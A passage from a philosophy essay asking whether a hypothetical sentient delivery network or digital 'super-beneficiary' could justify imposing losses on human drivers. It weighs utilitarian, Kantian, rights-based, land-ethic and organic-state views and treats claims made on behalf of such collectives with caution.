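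To keep humans from losing everything, Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. Total well-being would be almost as high as possible, and humans could still be extremely rich because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create so much wealth. This is a good answer when the resource is money or energy. It is less useful when the network gains by taking drivers' sleep and free time, because a driver left with 0.01 percent of that time couldn't live well.

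The drivers have a better reply if the new being doesn't exist yet. If they refuse the merger, no network exists to be harmed. On a strict "person-affecting" view, morality is about making people happy and gives us no reason to create more happy people, so nobody has a duty to create a super-beneficiary at existing people's expense. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this view also implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people find hard to believe. A milder version, which gives existing people extra weight, avoids that implication and still favours caution. But the reply stops working once the being exists, so it is much easier to justify refusing to create such a being than refusing to help it afterwards.

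Nozick also raised the possibility of beings that stand to us as we stand to animals. Most people think we may sometimes sacrifice an animal for a person, but not a person for an animal or for another person. This view could follow from either of two rules, one that forbids sacrificing a person for anyone and one that allows it only for the sake of a higher being. The two rules agree about every case people have faced, so we can't tell from moral experience which is correct.

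Nozick imagined visitors who claim to have passed through fourteen stages of moral development beyond ours, and to see now that they may sacrifice us. The example is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't show that a superorganism's interests could override people's until someone can say what would make it higher than a person. As Nozick remarked, a later stage isn't necessarily a better one, since people also reach senility by passing through earlier stages.

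### The separateness of persons

A person who has a tooth filled suffers the pain but also gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians wrongly extend this kind of trade-off from one person to a whole society. He wrote, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in Chappell and Meissner, *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, 2023). If each worker loses 6 units so that the network can gain 7,000, the workers get none of that gain.

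Nozick argued similarly that there is "no social entity with a good that undergoes some sacrifice". He held that there are only individuals, and that using one of them for the benefit of the others benefits only the others. The network in the imagined case does have a good, so he would be wrong about the social entity. But his objection would still hold, because the network would be one more separate being. Its gain would not make up for a driver's loss any more than a stranger's gain would, unless she somehow shared in what the network felt.

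In an essay reprinted in *Reading Nozick* (1981), Thomas Nagel replied that making trade-offs between people doesn't require believing in a social entity, only thinking, as most people do, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one to receive it. Chappell and Meissner add that those who would benefit are also separate people with only one life each, so the person who loses out can't reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts this. Weighing people's interests also doesn't mean treating people as interchangeable. An art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret the loss of that particular painting.

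These replies show that separateness doesn't rule out every trade-off, but not that it counts for nothing. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely", and the more moderate claim is more plausible. A driver's separateness could strongly protect her without making it always wrong to burden her for someone else's sake.

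One moderate view gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Suppose, for example, that each life adds the square root of its welfare to the total. A worwho falls from 10 to 4 then reduces the total by about 1.16 (from 3.16 to 2), and 1,000 workers reduce it by about 1,162. If the network starts at zero, the square root of its gain, W, has to exceed 1,162 to outweigh that loss, so W must be more than about 1.35 million. If the gain went instead to 1,000 separate digital minds that also started at zero, each would need only about 1.35 units, or 1,350 in total. On this view, the total gain must therefore be about 1,000 times larger if it goes to one network than if it is split equally among 1,000 minds.

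Another approach is to compare individual claims one at a time instead of adding them up. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and the only way to spare him an hour of severe pain is to interrupt a football match. Most people think he should come first, however many viewers are enjoying the game. This approach seems to protect individuals from large groups, but it could also favour a network over a thousand drivers. A network with a welfare of its own would be a single subject too, and it might be the one in Jones's position. If it stood to gain 7 units of welfare and each driver stood to lose 6, it would have the strongest individual claim.

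| Way of deciding | W needed if the network certainly has welfare | W needed if the chance is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | More than 6,000 | More than 600,000 |
| Total of square roots, which favours the badly off | More than about 1.35 million | More than about 13.5 billion |
| Strongest individual claim | More than 6 | More than 600 |
| Nobody may impose such losses without consent | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

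The square root is one of many possible weightings, and a gentler one would produce lower figures. The third row also leaves out how badly off each subject is, which many who compare individual claims think is important. Still, the range is so wide that the choice of moral theory matters far more than any likely improvement in measuring W.

### Using people merely as means

Kant's Formula of Humanity gives the drivers the strictest protection. It requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* illustrates it with a surgeon who takes vital organs from an unwilling donor to save five patients. Kantians think this is wrong even though more people live. Kant himself seems to have allowed no exceptions. If so, no value of W could justify treating the drivers merely as a means.

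The principle's scope is hard to define. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child doesn't seem to use the spectator, who was just in the way. On one account, a person uses someone only if she intends that person's presence or participation to help her reach her goal. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to, so the lender can't agree to what is really happening.

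A haulage firm that told its drivers they could refuse shifts without penalty, then secretly ranked them by refusals, would be doing much the same as the borrower. A firm that explained the ranking openly would be harder to judge, since the drivers could agree to it, though perhaps only because they had no better offer. The case would be harder still if the ranking came from thousands of automatic bids and nobody had intended anything about a particular driver. The people who set up the bidding might have been careless, but it isn't clear that anyone used the drivers in Kant's sense.

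The best reply for those who sum welfare is that they don't treat anyone merely as a means. In *The Mere Means Objection*, Chappell (2023) argues that a utilitarian who sacrifices one person for five would have given up a great deal to spare that person, which nobody would do for a mere tool. He compares the person to a friend who draws the short straw for an unpleasant chore. The result is bad for that friend, but everyone's interests counted equally in the decision.

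This is a fair defence of a utilitarian who has counted the drivers' losses, but it doesn't defend an actual network whose programs give no weight to the drivers' sleep or safety. The comparison with drawing straws also fits less well here, because the drivers never had a chance of winning. Kerstein (2023) reports in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* that Ronald Green would allow a use of someone that the person could accept impartially. Suppose a driver had to decide about the merger without knowing which of the 1,001 subjects she would turn out to be. Her expected welfare would rise if W were above 6,000. But she could be impartial and still refuse, because she would have 1,000 chances in 1,001 of losing 6 units and only one of being the delivery network.

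### Conscription and quarantine

People already accept some large sacrifices for the sake of a group. Britain began conscripting men for the First World War in 1916. New York's health authorities isolated Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without feeling ill, for about 26 years in total. If either policy was right, it can sometimes be right to impose a great loss on one person without compensating them.

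A Kantian can justify quarantine more easily than conscription. Like the usher who moves the spectator, the officials are removing a danger and don't need the patient to contribute anything. An army does use its conscripts, so a Kantian has to say either that conscription is wrong, as some people believe, or that citizens could all agree to share the burden of defending each other. Britain's law allowed men to apply for exemption on grounds of conscience even in wartime.

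But quarantine protects other people from disease, and conscription for a justified war protects them from death or conquest. To find out whether we think a state's own survival is worth a sacrifice, we need a case in which the state disappears and its people are not much worse off. Czechoslovakia split into two countries at the end of 1992 without a war. Many of its citizens regretted the split, but hardly anyone thinks soldiers should have died to keep the country together for its own sake. So conscription and quarantine are good evidence against an absolute ban on sacrificing some people for others, but they give almost no support to the idea that a collective has claims of its own.

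### What a group agent can claim

List and Pettit conclude, in Briggs's summary, that we ought to grant group agents legal rights and responsibilities, but that their rights should be more limited than those of individuals. A haulage firm, for example, needs a right to own vans so that people can trade with it and hold it to its contracts. If that right stopped serving people, a legislature could take it away without wronging the firm itself.

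Philosophers disagree about whether groups can have moral rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, almost nobody denies that individuals can have rights, but many people reject the idea that groups can have moral ones. Even a group capable of having rights may not have any. *Why Moral Rights of Free Speech for Business Corporations Cannot Be Justified* quotes Adina Preda, who argued that corporations have enough agency to hold rights but warned that this doesn't imply that any such group "actually has moral rights".

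The strongest reply to List and Pettit is that their position would be unfair to a group that could feel. If the network suffered, protecting it only when this was useful to people would seem arbitrary, much as it is arbitrary to condemn cruelty to dogs only because it upsets their owners. Shulman and Bostrom defend a related principle, that two beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

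List could accept much of this, since his own view depends on companies having no experiences. The principle about what beings are made of gives the network's case less support, because it applies only to beings that are otherwise alike, and a network and a driver would differ in almost every way. It might rule out ignoring the network's suffering, but it wouldn't establish how much that suffering counts. List and Pettit's position seems right for existing firms, since it is so doubtful that they have experiences.

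### The land ethic

Environmental philosophers have already debated whether the good of a whole can override that of its human members. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the ecologist Aldo Leopold proposed judging actions by whether they tend to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", an approach he called the land ethic. The biotic community included the soils, waters, plants and animals of a place, with people as ordinary members.

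In a 1980 essay, *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair*, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott defended an extreme version of Leopold's proposal. He made the good of the community the ultimate measure of right and wrong, so the value of each member, including each human, depended on its contribution to that good. He suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears, allowing for differences in size, which would leave a few million people at most.

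Tom Regan called this kind of view "environmental fascism" in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He imagined having to kill either a rare wildflower or a human being, when there are plenty of humans and the flower contributes more to the community. If only the community's good counts, killing the human would apparently not be wrong. The same objection applies to valuing the delivery network's drivers only for their contribution to it, since a new van might contribute more than an ageing driver.

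Callicott revised his view in *The Conceptual Foundations of the Land Ethic* (1987), arguing that people belong to several communities at once and that duties to nature add to older duties to family and country without cancelling them. He later offered two rules for conflicts between these duties. Duties to closer, longer-established communities come before duties to larger, more recent ones, but duties that arise from stronger interests can take priority over those that arise from weaker ones. He applied the rules to logging in the ancient forests of the American Northwest and concluded that preserving the forests mattered more than the jobs that depended on cutting them down.

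The revised view protects people's lives but not always their livelihoods. Under similar rules, the drivers could refuse to risk their lives on an icy road to deliver parcels on time, but they might have to give up a free evening if the network would otherwise collapse. Critics have complained that the two rules don't follow from Leopold's principle, and they seem to be right. To answer Regan, Callicott had to give individuals claims that don't depend on the good of the whole. He is one of the leading defenders of wholes, so this is fairly good evidence that the pure version is untenable.

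The parallel is limited because the two sides were arguing about whether a forest's integrity was valuable, and neither thought a forest could suffer. A being that could feel pain would have a stronger claim than a forest does. But this would only mean that the network's interests count too, which wouldn't restore the idea that everyone else counts merely as a contributor.

### Organic theories of the state

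Governments have acted on the idea that a society is an organism whose interests override those of its members. Mussolini's Grand Council of Fascism declared in its 1927 Charter of Labour that the Italian nation was an organism with ends superior to those of the individuals who made it up. In Germany, the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the jurist Karl Binding published a book in 1920 arguing for the killing of severely disabled people. Hoche compared the state to a body, which gets rid of parts that have become worthless or harmful. Many historians regard the book as an important influence on the Nazi programme in which doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients in 1940 and 1941.

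An idea can be abused and still be true, so this history doesn't rule out a collective having a welfare. People have also used the same picture of society to support very different politics. Spencer used it to argue for a state that did very little, though Huxley thought it favoured strict control by the state. In the 1890s, the French politician Léon Bourgeois drew on the way the parts of an organism depend on each other to argue for progressive taxes and social insurance.

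Hoche's conclusion does follow fairly directly, though, if a state is a body and citizens matter only as its parts, so he did not merely misuse a harmless theory. The dangerous premise is that the parts don't matter in their own right. Someone could believe that a state or a network has a welfare, include it in the total and still give every citizen full weight. They would have no reason to accept Hoche's argument.

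Even this milder view requires a figure for W, and judging from the history, the people who supply it are likely to have a stake in the answer. In Italy and Germany, those who ruled the nation or hoped to shape its policies announced what it needed, and the people who were harmed had no way to check. Because such claims have so often served the people who made them, a new one should start with a low probability and need evidence from somebody who doesn't stand to gain. If the retailers announced that late parcels caused the network great distress, the drivers would have good reason to be suspicious, since the retailers would want the parcels on time anyway.
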